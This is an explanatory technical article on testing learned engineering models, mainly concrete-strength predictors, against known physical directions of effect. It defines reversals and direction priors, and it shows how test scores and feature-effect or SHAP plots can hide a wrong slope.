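# Checking Learned Models Against Known Physical Directions: How Reversed Effects Are Detected, Prevented and Counted

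## What does it mean for an accurate model to reverse a known physical relationship?

Engineers use machine learning to predict quantities that are slow or expensive to measure, such as the strength of a concrete mix or how long a column survives in a fire. The model is a function that takes inputs, such as the amounts of cement and water, and returns an output, such as strength. A computer adjusts the function's parameters so that its outputs match recorded cases. For many such problems, engineers already know whether increasing an input raises or lowers the output. A model reverses this relationship when its prediction changes in the opposite direction, and it can do so while predicting most cases well.

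Concrete gives a plain example. Abrams (1919), in *Design of Concrete Mixtures*, drew on about 50,000 tests, most of them compression tests of concrete and mortar, and concluded that for given materials the strength depends on the ratio of water to cement:

$$S = \frac{A}{B^{x}}$$

Here $S$ is the strength, $x$ the water-to-cement ratio, and $A$ and $B$ are constants that depend on the cement, the age of the concrete and the curing. Abrams measured the ratio by volume, but engineers now mostly use weight. *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models* (Naser, 2025) gives $A = 96.55$ and $B = 8.2$ for concrete 28 days old. With these values, the formula gives a strength of 41.6 megapascals (MPa) at a ratio of 0.4, 33.7 at 0.5 and 27.3 at 0.6. More water weakens the concrete because the excess evaporates and leaves pores.

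Models with good scores do not always follow this rule. Qu, Song and Wang (2026), in *Reliability-based mix design for concrete compressive strength*, trained a neural network on a public set of 1,030 mixes. It explained 89% of the variation in strength among mixes not used in training. Yet they note that purely data-driven models occasionally produce spurious oscillations in the curve of strength against water. Wherever such a curve rises with the cement fixed, the model predicts stronger concrete from a wetter mix.

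In *Explainable Concrete Strength Prediction with Amortized Gaussian Process*, Duan, Gong and colleagues compared several models on 9,151 mixes from a concrete producer. The most accurate model failed to reproduce the expected effect of water on strength at ratios outside 0.3 to 0.5. It did worse on fly ash, an industrial by-product that replaces part of the cement. Above roughly 30% replacement, it predicted 28-day strength equal to or higher than that of pure cement, although the chemistry implies a loss. The data included replacement levels up to 40%, so the model made this error even within the range of the data. A model they built around a known strength-time relation followed the expected trends and scored almost the same (0.884 against 0.895, on a scale where 1 is perfect).

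The fault also occurs outside models of concrete. Some models of earthquake ground failure have reversed the known effect of shaking strength, and Poudel and Kandel, in *Physics-guided neural network with an asymmetric safety loss for fire resistance prediction*, report physics violation rates of 67.7% and 55.3% for two ordinary models of strengthened beams.

### How engineers score a model

To build a model, an engineer splits the recorded cases into training data, used to fit the model's parameters, and test data, held back from fitting. The average error on the test data (the test error) indicates how well the model will do on new cases of the same kind. Naser fitted a model of fire resistance to about 140 fire tests of concrete columns. Its predictions were off by an average of 22.7 minutes on the training data and 32.1 minutes on the test data.

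Those figures are mean absolute errors: the average size of the miss, whatever its sign. The commonest score in engineering papers is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a measured value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction for it and $\bar{y}$ the average of the measured values. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average every time scores 0. Where the output is a class (fails or does not fail), the simplest score is classification accuracy, the share of cases that the model puts in the right class. All of these add up over separate cases. None of them compares two predictions for the same case with one input changed, which is where a reversal would show.

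The usual model types also have no built-in constraint on the direction of an input's effect. A decision tree sorts cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and predicts the average output of the training cases with the same answers. A random forest, the most accurate model in the comparison by Duan and colleagues, averages many trees grown on random resamples of the data. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it; XGBoost is a common implementation. Naser got an R² of 0.948 from gradient boosting with default settings on the same 1,030 mixes that Qu and colleagues used. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights. All of these models are fitted to match the data closely, and the direction of each input's effect is a by-product of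 that fitting.

### Defining direction and reversal

Write $f$ for the model and $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ for its inputs. The function is increasing in input $j$ if, for every setting of the other inputs,

$$f(x_1, \ldots, a, \ldots, x_n) \le f(x_1, \ldots, b, \ldots, x_n) \quad \text{whenever } a \le b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two values of input $j$. It is decreasing if the inequality between the two predictions runs the other way, and monotone in that input if it is one or the other. Federated XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of software documentation, defines its direction settings with the same inequality.

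The difference between the two predictions,

$$\Delta_j = f(x_1, \ldots, b, \ldots, x_n) - f(x_1, \ldots, a, \ldots, x_n),$$

is the all-else-equal effect of moving input $j$ from $a$ to $b$. A direction prior is a statement, made before anyone looks at the model, that this effect is never negative (or never positive) when $b$ is larger than $a$. A reversal is a case in which the effect has the forbidden sign.

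For a smooth function, one could state the same condition in terms of the slope. This does not work for trees, because their output changes in steps, so the slope is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which presents a model that predicts how well substances dissolve, therefore treats its slope conditions as statements about differences.

The words "for every setting" make this a strict requirement. Even if a model's predicted strength falls with water on average across all mixes, the model contains a reversal if predicted strength rises for one kind of mix between ratios of 0.30 and 0.35. A flat stretch is not a reversal. Every tree's predictions are flat beyond its outermost split, so a forest whose predictions no longer change with water at a ratio of 0.6 doesn't violate the direction prior, though it is useless for comparing mixes there.

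A direction prior also needs a range over which it applies. Abrams claimed his law only for workable mixes and left dry concretes out of the published curve, noting that they would have made it fall at low water-cement ratios. Naser explains that with very little water, some of the cement never reacts. So a model that predicts weaker concrete at very low ratios may be correct.

Data on very dry mixes are often too sparse to show whether removing more water eventually weakens the material. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026), an AI model used 300 concrete mixes in its prompt to set the weights of a small neural network directly, without training. It limited the benefit of removing water because the two driest mixes were 8 and 15 MPa weaker than a straight-line extrapolation predicted. Those two mixes determined the shape of the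 curve, and their shortfall does not show that strength actually drops as water is removed. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026) covers a cement-free binder made from slag. Its models all predicted that wetter mixes are generally weaker, but the point at which strength began to decline varied between models. Below a water ratio of 0.25, the tree-based models, especially XGBoost, predicted that strength would keep rising as the mix got drier.

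### How a good score can hide a wrong slope

Suppose 100 test mixes differ only in their water-to-cement ratio, and two models predict their strength in MPa. The measured strengths below are rounded values from the formula with Naser's constants, and the other numbers are invented.

| Water-to-cement ratio | Number of test mixes | Measured strength | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 | 51 | 42 | 49 |
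| 0.35 | 3 | 46 | 45 | 44 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 42 | 43 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 35 | 34 | 33 | 36 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 29 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 22 | 21 | 20 |

Model A has a mean absolute error of 1.16 MPa and an R² of 0.949, compared with 2.00 MPa and 0.922 for Model B, so anyone choosing by test score would pick Model A. But when the ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.35, Model A predicts that the concrete's strength increases by 3 MPa, while the measured strength falls by 5 MPa. Model B's predictions are slightly off everywhere, but they have the correct direction of change throughout.

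The failure lowers Model A's R² to 0.949. The score would be 0.980 if the model missed by only 1 MPa at 0.30, as it does elsewhere. But nobody sees the higher score, and 0.949 looks like the score of a good model with some noise.

Models are more likely to reverse a known relationship when data are sparse. In *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021), ordinary neural networks were trained on noisy samples of a logarithm, which always rises. The networks fitted the noise, and their curves fell in places. The experiment included versions with a gap in the middle of the data and with no data beyond a certain point.

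### Data, model and explanation

"The effect is backwards" can describe the data, the function the model learned, or an explanation computed from the model. In the data, it means that the output falls across the recorded cases where it should rise, while the other inputs also vary. In the learned function, it means that the effect of changing one input while holding the others fixed has the wrong sign. The phrase can also describe an explanation such as a SHAP value, which gives one input's share of one prediction, measured against a baseline prediction. *A methodology to assess and improve the physics consistency* attributes physical inconsistency in engineering networks to the learned relation between inputs and output. That is the right place to look, but people often look at the data or the explanation instead.

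The best measurements that separate a model's accuracy from the direction of its effects come from medicine. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used XGBoost to predict whether bladder cancer would return in 435 trial patients. They took the expected direction of effect for seven inputs from clinical guidelines. For each patient, they changed one input to the next-worse value, kept the rest fixed, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They ran this test on an ordinary model and on a matching model trained to follow all seven directions. The two models ranked patients about equally well, with a 0.718 chance for the ordinary model and 0.723 for the constrained one of placing a patient whose cancer returned above one whose cancer did not.

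The expected relationship between tumour stage and recurrence was reversed in the data. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at the mildest stage and 28.4% at the next, probably because doctors treated the sicker patients more aggressively. The ordinary model learned this reversed relationship and predicted a lower risk for a higher stage in 74.3% of the tests. The constrained model, trained on the same patients, never did, and its SHAP values for stage had the wrong direction only 2.1% of the time. A constrained model can therefore get the direction of an effect right even when its training data show the opposite, although here the constraint worked mostly by reducing the influence of stage to almost nothing.

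In the data, as in the guidelines, recurrence increased with the number of tumours. The ordinary model still reversed this effect in 19.7% of the tests, once by 11.9 percentage points. Its SHAP values rose with the number of tumours (a rank correlation of 0.84), so someone reading a SHAP plot would have concluded that the model had the direction right. I find this the most instructive of their results because the reversal isn't visible in either the data or the SHAP values.

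An explanation can also be wrong when the model is right. In the constrained version of the model, no input's effect could reverse, yet the SHAP values for age pointed in the wrong direction 10.8% of the time. Those for the number of tumours did so 4.5% of the time, even though the data also showed the correct direction for that input.

Simple arithmetic shows one way this happens. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the SHAP value for a linear model as

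$$\beta_j (x_j - \mu_j),$$

the slope times the distance of the input from its average. Take a model in which strength falls by 80 MPa per unit of water-to-cement ratio, with an average ratio of 0.5. A mix at 0.4 gets a SHAP value of +8 for its water ratio. The plus sign means that this mix is drier than average, and a reader who takes it to mean that water strengthens concrete has reversed a correct model. Measured from a baseline of 0.35 instead, the same mix gets −4.

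More complicated models have the same weakness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work in which changing the baseline could reverse the signs that one attribution method gave most features, even though the model and input stayed the same. Naser used the fire-resistance forest to compare SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. The two methods gave some inputs opposite signs for the same column.

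A correlation table tests only the data, and a SHAP plot is at best indirect evidence about the function the model has learned. Changing an input and rerunning the model tests that function directly, but only at the points tried.

### Why a small wrong region matters in design

Engineers use models to search for designs as well as to predict ordinary mixes. A reversal that affects 2 mixes in 100 might be tolerable if the models were used only for prediction. *BOxCrete* (2026) presents an open-source model for both forecasting strength and optimising mixes. In *Partial Inverse Design of High-Performance Concrete Using Cooperative Neural Networks* (2025), feedback from a trained strength model guides a second network as it fills in the missing ingredients of a mix.

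A search compares many candidates and keeps the one with the best prediction, so it tends to select one where the model errs in the favourable direction. Making cement causes most of concrete's carbon emissions, and a natural goal is the mix with the least cement that still reaches a required strength. If that strength is 28 MPa, the search should stop at a water-to-cement ratio of about 0.59, according to the formula above. But suppose the model has a reversal at the wet end and predicts 30 MPa at a ratio of 0.80, where the formula gives 18 MPa. The search will select that mix, however rare such mixes were in the test data, because it needs the least cement for a given amount of water.

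Naser's column study describes using the forest trained on about 140 fire tests to search some 1,000,000 randomly generated column designs for ones that would last at least 120 minutes. The best design had a predicted resistance of 143.65 minutes, about 24 minutes above the requirement, but the model's average test error was 32 minutes.

Searches can also lead to mixes for which there is little data. Qu and colleagues recommend a water-to-binder ratio of 0.33 to 0.36 for 40 MPa concrete (binder is cement plus the by-products that replace part of it). Among 28-day tests, they count 284 mixes with ratios above 0.40 but only 12 in the recommended band with at least 300 kg of cement per cubic metre. Eleven of those 12 reached 40 MPa, which supports the recommendation, but the sample is small. Their estimated uncertainty in predictions grows from about 3 MPa in the middle of the range, where there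 is plenty of data, to about 8 MPa at the low-ratio edge.

Duan and colleagues expect mixes optimised for low emissions to lie far outside the range the industry now pours. They split their data at random, so the test mixes resembled the training mixes, and the forest's leading score did not depend on its predictions for mixes that far outside the range.

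## How is a physical expectation written down so that a model can be tested against it?

"More water makes concrete weaker" is true but too incomplete to test a model against. A tester also needs to know whether the cement stays fixed as the water increases, which mixes the statement covers, and how large a strength change in the wrong direction can be ignored. A usable direction prior names the input, the output and the sign. It also specifies details that engineers tend to leave unspoken: which quantities stay fixed, the range over which the sign holds, the smallest input change worth testing, the tolerance for noise, and the source of the expectation.

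How far an expected sign can be trusted depends on its source. A governing equation gives a sign wherever its assumptions hold, while controlled experiments give one only over the range they covered. Formulas in design codes often include safety margins, so their trends can reflect caution as well as physics.

Where there is no formula, the expectation usually comes from expert judgement. Poursanidis, Link and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Shape Knowledge into Regression Models*, describe a way to collect it. An expert looks at plots of a first model fitted only to data, states how the output ought to behave, and then inspects a new model trained to comply. The steps repeat until the expert finds nothing wrong. For press hardening, in which a press shapes and cools hot sheet metal, they required hardness to rise with furnace temperature and cooling time, and to fall with the time between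 furnace and press. They set no direction for the fourth input, the press force. Leaving an input without an expected direction is better than guessing one, and in a milling case they dropped a rule that conflicted with the data. The method is weak as a source of tests because the expert sees the model's curves before committing to a direction, and a plausible curve can influence the answer.

### Finding the sign by differentiation

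For a long, uniform soil slope that could slide along a plane parallel to its surface, textbooks give the factor of safety as

$$F = \frac{c + (\gamma z \cos^2\beta - u)\tan\varphi}{\gamma z \sin\beta\cos\beta}$$

This is the soil's strength divided by the stress pulling it downhill, so the slope fails when $F$ drops below 1. Here $c$ is the soil's cohesion, $\varphi$ its friction angle, $\gamma$ its weight per cubic metre, $z$ the depth of the plane, $\beta$ the slope angle and $u$ the water pressure in the soil at that depth. Differentiating with respect to water pressure gives

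$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial u} = -\frac{\tan\varphi}{\gamma z \sin\beta\cos\beta},$$

which is negative for every slope. "Higher water pressure never makes the slope safer" is therefore a prior without exceptions, as far as the formula is right. Soil weight is different:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \gamma} = -\frac{c - u\tan\varphi}{\gamma^2 z \sin\beta\cos\beta}.$$

Heavier soil pulls harder downhill, but it also presses the soil together and so increases friction. The added weight lowers the factor of safety when $c > u\tan\varphi$ and raises it when $c < u\tan\varphi$. Take a 20° slope with the slip plane 3 m down, a cohesion $c$ of 5 kilopascals (kPa) and a friction angle $\varphi$ of 30°. When the slope is dry, raising the soil's weight from 18 to 20 kilonewtons per cubic metre lowers the factor of safety from 1.87 to 1.85. With a water pressure $u$ of 20 kPa, the same change raises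 it from 1.21 to 1.25. A tester who wrote "heavier soil is less safe" would report a fault in a model that had learned the wet case correctly. The prior should therefore be restricted to cases where $c > u\tan\varphi$.

The derivative also holds water pressure constant as the soil gets heavier, but in the field, soil often gets heavier because it has taken up water.

### When one input can't change alone

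Concrete mixes have the same difficulty in a stricter form. The Federal Highway Administration's *Concrete Mixture Optimization Using Statistical Methods* explains that the volume fractions of the ingredients must add up to one, so an engineer cannot choose all of them independently. Suppose a tester adds 20 kg of water to one row of a table of mixes and leaves the other columns alone. The row now describes a cubic metre that contains 1.02 cubic metres of material, but a model will still return a prediction for it.

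The size of the problem shows up in an equation that the Federal Highway Administration fitted to 36 batches:

$$S = -45.22\,w + 89.15\,c - 3.809\,s + 1972\,p + 38.36\,g + 87.19\,h$$

$S$ is the 28-day strength in MPa. The inputs are the volume fractions of water ($w$), cement ($c$), silica fume ($s$, a fine powder that replaces some cement), superplasticizer ($p$, which makes wet concrete flow with less water), coarse aggregate ($g$) and fine aggregate ($h$). The table gives the change in $S$ calculated from this equation when the volume fraction of cement or water rises by 0.02 (20 litres per cubic metre).

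| What gives way | 0.02 more cement | 0.02 more water |
|---|---|---|
| Only water (for cement) or only cement (for water) | +2.7 | −2.7 |
| Only coarse aggregate | +1.0 | −1.7 |
| Only fine aggregate | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| Everything else, in proportion to its volume | +0.8 | −2.4 |
| Everything else, in proportion to its volume above its lower limit | −0.3 | −4.1 |
| The other five ingredients equally | −6.4 | −9.6 |

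The two "in proportion" rows start from the mix that the experimenters repeated five times. They follow two standard conventions, Cox's direction and Piepel's direction, as named in the help page *Cox's and Piepel's component directions through the design space* for the statistics software Minitab. For cement, the two effects are small and have opposite signs.

The agency's results also list the −6.4 in the last row as the effect of cement. Almost all of it comes from removing superplasticizer. An equal split removes 0.004 of superplasticizer, but the tested mixes ranged only from 0.0046 to 0.0074, so no two of them differed by that much. The figure is therefore not good evidence that cement weakens concrete. The equation explains less than half of the variation in strength (an R² of 0.48), and its individual entries are rough. But extra water lowers the strength in every row, whereas the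 sign for cement depends on what the cement replaces.

A prior for linked inputs should therefore describe a joint change. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the mix and $\mathbf{d}$ lists how much each ingredient moves, the condition for water replacing cement is

$$f(\mathbf{x} + t\,\mathbf{d}) \le f(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{for } t > 0,$$

with $+1$ for water, $-1$ for cement and zero elsewhere, all by volume. Changing the inputs achieves the same thing. The agency's second set-up uses the water-to-cement ratio and the volume fractions of the two aggregates, which can vary independently. With the aggregates fixed, a higher ratio can only mean that water has taken the place of cement.

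### Orderings, thresholds and peaks

Swapping one ingredient for another compares the effects of two inputs, and such a comparison can be a prior in its own right. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call this pairwise monotonicity. Input $\beta$ matters more than input $\gamma$ in the strong sense if

$$f(x_\beta,\; x_\gamma + k) \le f(x_\beta + k,\; x_\gamma) \quad \text{for every } k > 0$$

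at all values of the inputs. In the weak sense, the inequality has to hold only where $x_\beta = x_\gamma$. Both versions also require the output to rise with each input separately, so water and cement would not qualify, although the inequality for swapping them has the same form.

*Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) shows why the weak version is sometimes right. A science department may value a better maths score over a better verbal score when an applicant's two scores are equal, but the verbal score may matter more for an applicant with excellent maths and very poor verbal skills. Both versions need inputs in comparable units, so they can compare a kilogram of cement with a kilogram of fly ash, but not a metre of depth with a degree of slope.

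A model can get the direction of each of two inputs right and still get the ordering between them wrong. In a credit example from Chen and Ye, a model adds one term for payments 30 to 59 days late and another for payments more than 60 days late. The predicted chance of default rises with each, but it is 0.5 for a borrower with one late payment of each kind and 0.4 for a borrower with two of the longer kind. The first borrower could therefore lower the predicted risk by waiting another month to pay. The model fitted its training data exactly, but the data contained no borrower with one late payment of each kind. Chen and Ye also prove that a smooth additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input, often cannot satisfy the strong version. That version requires the slope for $\beta$ to be at least as large as the slope for $\gamma$ at every pair of values, so if the effect of $\beta$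 levels off anywhere, the curve for $\gamma$ has to be flat everywhere.

Some expectations limit the value of the output. An engineer might require a model never to predict a strength as high as 40 MPa for a mix with a water-to-cement ratio above 0.8, or might limit the predicted strength only when the ratio is high and the concrete is less than three days old. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, writes rules of both kinds for earthquake ground failure. A direction prior cannot replace such rules, because predicted strength can fall steadily as the ratio rises and still be far too high at 0.8.

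Other relationships change direction, so any single sign is wrong for them. Compacted soil gets denser as it gets wetter, up to an optimum moisture content, and less dense beyond it. The stability of an asphalt mix also peaks with its bitumen content, and a wing's lift increases with its angle to the airflow until the wing stalls. *Shape-Constrained Distributional Optimization via Importance-Weighted Sample Average Approximation* (2024) defines a function as unimodal if it never falls before some point $c$ and never rises after it. The analyst must give $c$ in advance, which can be hard because the peak may move. Heavier compaction, for example, lowers the optimum moisture content. A simple remedy is to write one prior for each side of the peak and leave a gap between them wide enough to cover its movement. For functions of several inputs, *Global Optimization Networks* (2022) notes that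 requiring a single peak along every slice is stricter than requiring a single peak overall.

Experts may also have looser knowledge, which Poursanidis and colleagues express as upper and lower bounds, limits on curvature, and a "rebound" rule that restricts how far an output may rise again after falling.

### Choosing the step and the tolerance

The tolerance can be much smaller than laboratory scatter, as long as it exceeds rounding error and ignores only differences too small to affect a design. Repeat batches in the Federal Highway Administration's experiment had a standard deviation of about 3.4 MPa at 28 days. With a tolerance that large, Model A in the previous section's invented example would pass, even though it predicted a rise of 3 MPa where the strength really fell by 5 MPa. Scatter can hide the direction of an effect when only two batches are compared, but Abrams's law rests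 on far more than two, and a trained model normally returns the same prediction for the same mix every time.

A suitable tolerance also depends on the step size. Suppose the tester raises the ratio by 0.01 at a time and ignores rises of up to 0.5 MPa. A model whose prediction rises by 0.4 MPa at each step passes every test, although its prediction rises by 8 MPa between ratios of 0.40 and 0.60. With steps of 0.05, the same model's prediction rises by 2 MPa at a time and the model fails. The same caution applies when Poursanidis and colleagues relax a constraint by a small amount $\varepsilon$, because the error from a permitted wrong slope adds up over a long range.

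### Screening a rule before using it

A rule can look complete and still be unfit for the case at hand. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, set out a procedure for catching this. Metamorphic testing is the software tester's term for checking how outputs from related inputs compare when nobody knows the correct output, and a direction test is a simple case of it. They admit a rule only if it meets four conditions:

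1. It has a basis in physics or in how the software must work.
2. The case meets the preconditions for the change.
3. After the change, the boundary conditions still fit the rule and the outputs remain comparable.
4. The tolerance is larger than the error of the measurement itself.

Their case study concerns fluid-flow simulators, not tabular data, but it has an example of each of the four possible decisions.

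| Decision | Grounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as a test | All four conditions hold | Renumbering the points of the grid must not change the predicted flow |
| Keep as a stress test only | Conditions 2 and 3 hold approximately | Mirror symmetry of flow past a cylinder that sits 7.2 mm off centre |
| Defer | Condition 4 is not yet settled | Conservation of mass, where even the reference flow shows an error |
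| Reject | A condition fails | A constant-density rule for air around a wing, where the density varies about 2.25-fold |

Three language models proposed 25 rules without access to the screening criteria. A panel of other models then kept 4, downgraded 2, deferred 6 and rejected 13.

Each test also measures how large the violation is relative to the tolerance and how far the changed case lies outside the rule's domain. Li and colleagues attribute a violation to the model only when it is large and the case is inside the domain. On the off-centre cylinder, their simulator broke mirror symmetry in all ten frames, typically by four times the measurement error, but the uneven grid could have contributed. They then built a symmetric grid, on which the rule applied exactly. The simulator failed there too, with a relative error of 1.10 against a tolerance of one millionth, so the fault was in the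 model. However, the new grid had no cylinder, and the size of that error is a poor guide to errors in ordinary use.

For a concrete mix, the second part could be how far the water-to-cement ratio is from the stated range, or how far the total volume is from one cubic metre. Li and colleagues warn against averaging or ranking these distances across rules, because each rule has its own units.

### A completed prior for concrete

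The step, range and tolerance below are illustrative choices, and the expected change comes from Abrams's formula with Naser's constants.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Water-to-cement ratio, by weight |
| Output | Predicted 28-day compressive strength, in MPa |
| Sign | Strength never rises as the ratio rises |
| What stays fixed | Volumes of coarse and fine aggregate, type of cement, superplasticizer dose, curing |
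| What gives way | Cement, litre for litre |
| Range | Ratios of 0.40 to 0.60, both before and after the change |
| Exclusions | Mixes too dry to work; mixes with fly ash, slag or silica fume |
| Smallest change | 0.05, plus one comparison of the two ends of the range |
| Expected change | A fall of 3 to 4 MPa per step |
| Tolerance | 0.5 MPa |
| Source | Abrams's compression tests |

In one example mix, water and cement together fill 30% of the volume. At a water-to-cement ratio of 0.45, each cubic metre contains about 391 kg of cement and 176 kg of water. At 0.50, it contains 367 kg of cement and 183 kg of water, so if the model has separate columns for cement and water, the tester must change both. According to the formula, strength falls from 37.5 to 33.7 MPa. The model fails the test if its prediction for the second mix is more than 0.5 MPa above its prediction for the first.

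## What do feature-effect plots and SHAP values reveal about direction?

Comparing two predictions checks a model at one mix and for one change in an input. Effect curves plot the prediction over an input's whole range, and SHAP plots show how much an input contributes to each of many predictions. Most of these plots involve averaging, which can hide a reversed effect.

### Individual curves and their average

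Take a model $f$ and a table of $N$ cases. The individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve of case $i$ is the prediction for that case as input $j$ runs through a series of values $v$:

$$\text{ICE}_i(v) = f(v, \mathbf{x}_{i,-j})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{i,-j}$ stands for the other inputs of case $i$, which keep their recorded values. An ICE curve describes a single case, with no averaging, so each step along the curve is a direction test on that case.

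Partial dependence is the average of all the ICE curves:

$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(v, \mathbf{x}_{i,-j})$$

It averages over every recorded combination of the other inputs, whether or not that combination ever occurred together with $v$.

Suppose a model predicts ground movement at 100 sites. At 70 of them the prediction rises by 1 for each unit of shaking, and at the other 30 it falls by 1. The slope of the partial dependence curve is

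$$0.7 \times (+1) + 0.3 \times (-1) = +0.4.$$

The curve rises by 4 over ten units of shaking, which looks like a correct but modest effect. The ICE plot has 70 lines that rise by 10 and 30 that fall by 10.

Opposite effects can also cancel completely. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated data in which the output's slope against one input was −5 or +5, depending on the sign of another input. Gradient-boosted trees fitted to 1,000 of these cases learned both slopes, but the partial dependence curve was nearly flat. The ICE curves were roughly straight lines, some rising and some falling.

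The same paper gives a real-data example, a random forest that predicts house prices in districts of Boston. Partial dependence on the age of the houses was almost flat, yet for some districts the predicted price rose with age. Raw ICE curves can be hard to read because they start at different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues subtract from each curve its value at a chosen point, usually the lowest or highest value of the input, to make all curves start or end at zero. In the centred curves, interactions between age and the other inputs accounted for differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices.

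They then coloured the curves by the number of rooms. Predicted prices rose with age in districts with more rooms than the median and fell in the others. Colouring can therefore show which kind of case has a reversed effect. They also plotted the slope of each curve, which makes changes of sign easier to see. In the Boston model, the slopes were near zero up to an age value of about 60, above which some were positive and others negative.

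### When inputs move together

ICE and partial dependence change one input without regard to the others. If strong shaking occurs only close to a fault, both methods will still compute predictions for strong shaking far from one. The model has no training data there, so those predictions depend on how it extrapolates.

In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) shows how badly this can distort partial dependence. Apley fitted a regression tree with 100 end nodes to 200 cases, in which two inputs were almost equal and the output was exactly $x_1 + x_2^2$. For low values of $x_1$, partial dependence was far too high because it averaged in predictions for low $x_1$ combined with high $x_2$. The data contained no such combinations, and the tree overestimated the output for them.

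Partial dependence remained unreliable even with a better model. Apley added noise to the output and fitted a neural network to each of 50 fresh data sets. The cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, about as high as the noise allowed (0.972), but on many of the data sets partial dependence was too inaccurate to be useful. The curves accurately reflected the function the network had learned, but their averages included predictions from a region that no real case would enter. A direction prior with a properly stated range would exclude that region.

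Averaging the predictions only over cases whose recorded value is close to $v$ avoids impossible combinations. Apley calls the result a marginal plot and warns against it, because it mixes the effects of correlated inputs. For example, if the model is $f = -x_1 + 2x_2$ and the two inputs are nearly equal, cases with a higher $x_1$ also have a higher $x_2$, so the average prediction rises by about 1 for each unit of $x_1$. The all-else-equal effect of $x_1$ is −1, so the plot shows a reversal that the model does not contain.

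Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both problems by averaging changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The analyst cuts the range of the input into intervals with edges $z_0, z_1, \ldots, z_K$. For each case in an interval, the analyst moves the input from the lower edge to the upper edge, leaves the other inputs alone and records the change in the prediction. The ALE curve adds up the average changes:

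$$\text{ALE}(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i \in \text{interval } k} \left[ f(z_k, \mathbf{x}_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, \mathbf{x}_{i,-j}) \right] - \text{constant}$$

$N_k$ is the number of cases in interval $k$, and $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$. The constant only centres the curve vertically. Each average covers only the cases whose actual values fall in that interval, so no case moves further than the interval's width. In the model $-x_1 + 2x_2$, the term $2x_2$ is the same in both predictions and cancels, which leaves the correct slope of −1. In Apley's two experiments, the ALE curves stayed close to the true effects. ALE curves also need less computation, with two predictions per case regardless of the number of intervals, compared with 50 per case for a partial dependence curve with 50 points.

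Wide intervals bring back some of the impossible combinations, but narrow ones leave few cases in each average. Even with narrow intervals, linked ingredients still have to be analyzed as a ratio or changed together.

ALE is still an average, so it can also hide reversals. If the 30 reversed sites in the earlier example are spread evenly over the range of shaking, the ALE curve also has a slope of +0.4. But if the sites' shaking values are evenly spaced from 0 to 10 and the 30 reversed sites have the strongest shaking, the ALE curve rises by 7 and then falls by 3, while the partial dependence curve has a slope of +0.4 throughout.

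The shape of an ALE curve can also mislead when inputs interact. In the model $f = x_1 x_2$, the prediction is a straight line in $x_1$ for every fixed $x_2$, rising if $x_2$ is positive and falling if it is negative. When the inputs are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, Apley derives an ALE curve of $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$ for $x_1$. With a positive correlation this curve is U-shaped, which a reader might mistake for a relationship that changes direction as $x_1$ increases. Partial dependence is zero everywhere. Apley advises against interpreting single-input curves on their own when interactions are strong.

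### What a SHAP value measures

SHAP values divide a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. Let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. With $n$ inputs, the SHAP value of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \right].$$

Equivalently, we can reveal the inputs of a case one at a time, record how much the expected prediction changes when input $j$ appears, and average this change over all possible orders. The SHAP values of a case add up to its prediction minus the baseline prediction $v(\emptyset)$.

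The formula leaves open what the model should do about inputs that are not yet known. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several answers:

- Baseline Shapley gives the unknown inputs the values they have in one reference case.
- Random-baseline Shapley repeats this with reference cases drawn from the data and averages the results. Because it combines known inputs from one case with unknown inputs from another, it breaks the correlations between them.
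- Conditional SHAP averages over cases that share the known values, so it keeps the correlations.

The same choice separates two of the effect curves. When only input $j$ is known, $v(\{j\})$ is the partial dependence curve in the random-baseline version and the marginal plot in the conditional version. It is not always obvious which version a piece of software uses. Sundararajan and Najmi found the assumptions behind a widely used SHAP algorithm for trees unclear until its developer, Scott Lundberg, explained them by email.

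### Reading the trend instead of the sign

For a linear model, the random-baseline version gives the formula from the first section, $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, because revealing an input changes the prediction by the same amount whichever other inputs are already known. If the slope is positive, an input below $\mu_j$ has a negative SHAP value, so a negative value for a low input does not indicate a reversal. The trend shows the direction, because SHAP values rise as the input increases if the slope is positive and fall if it is negative.

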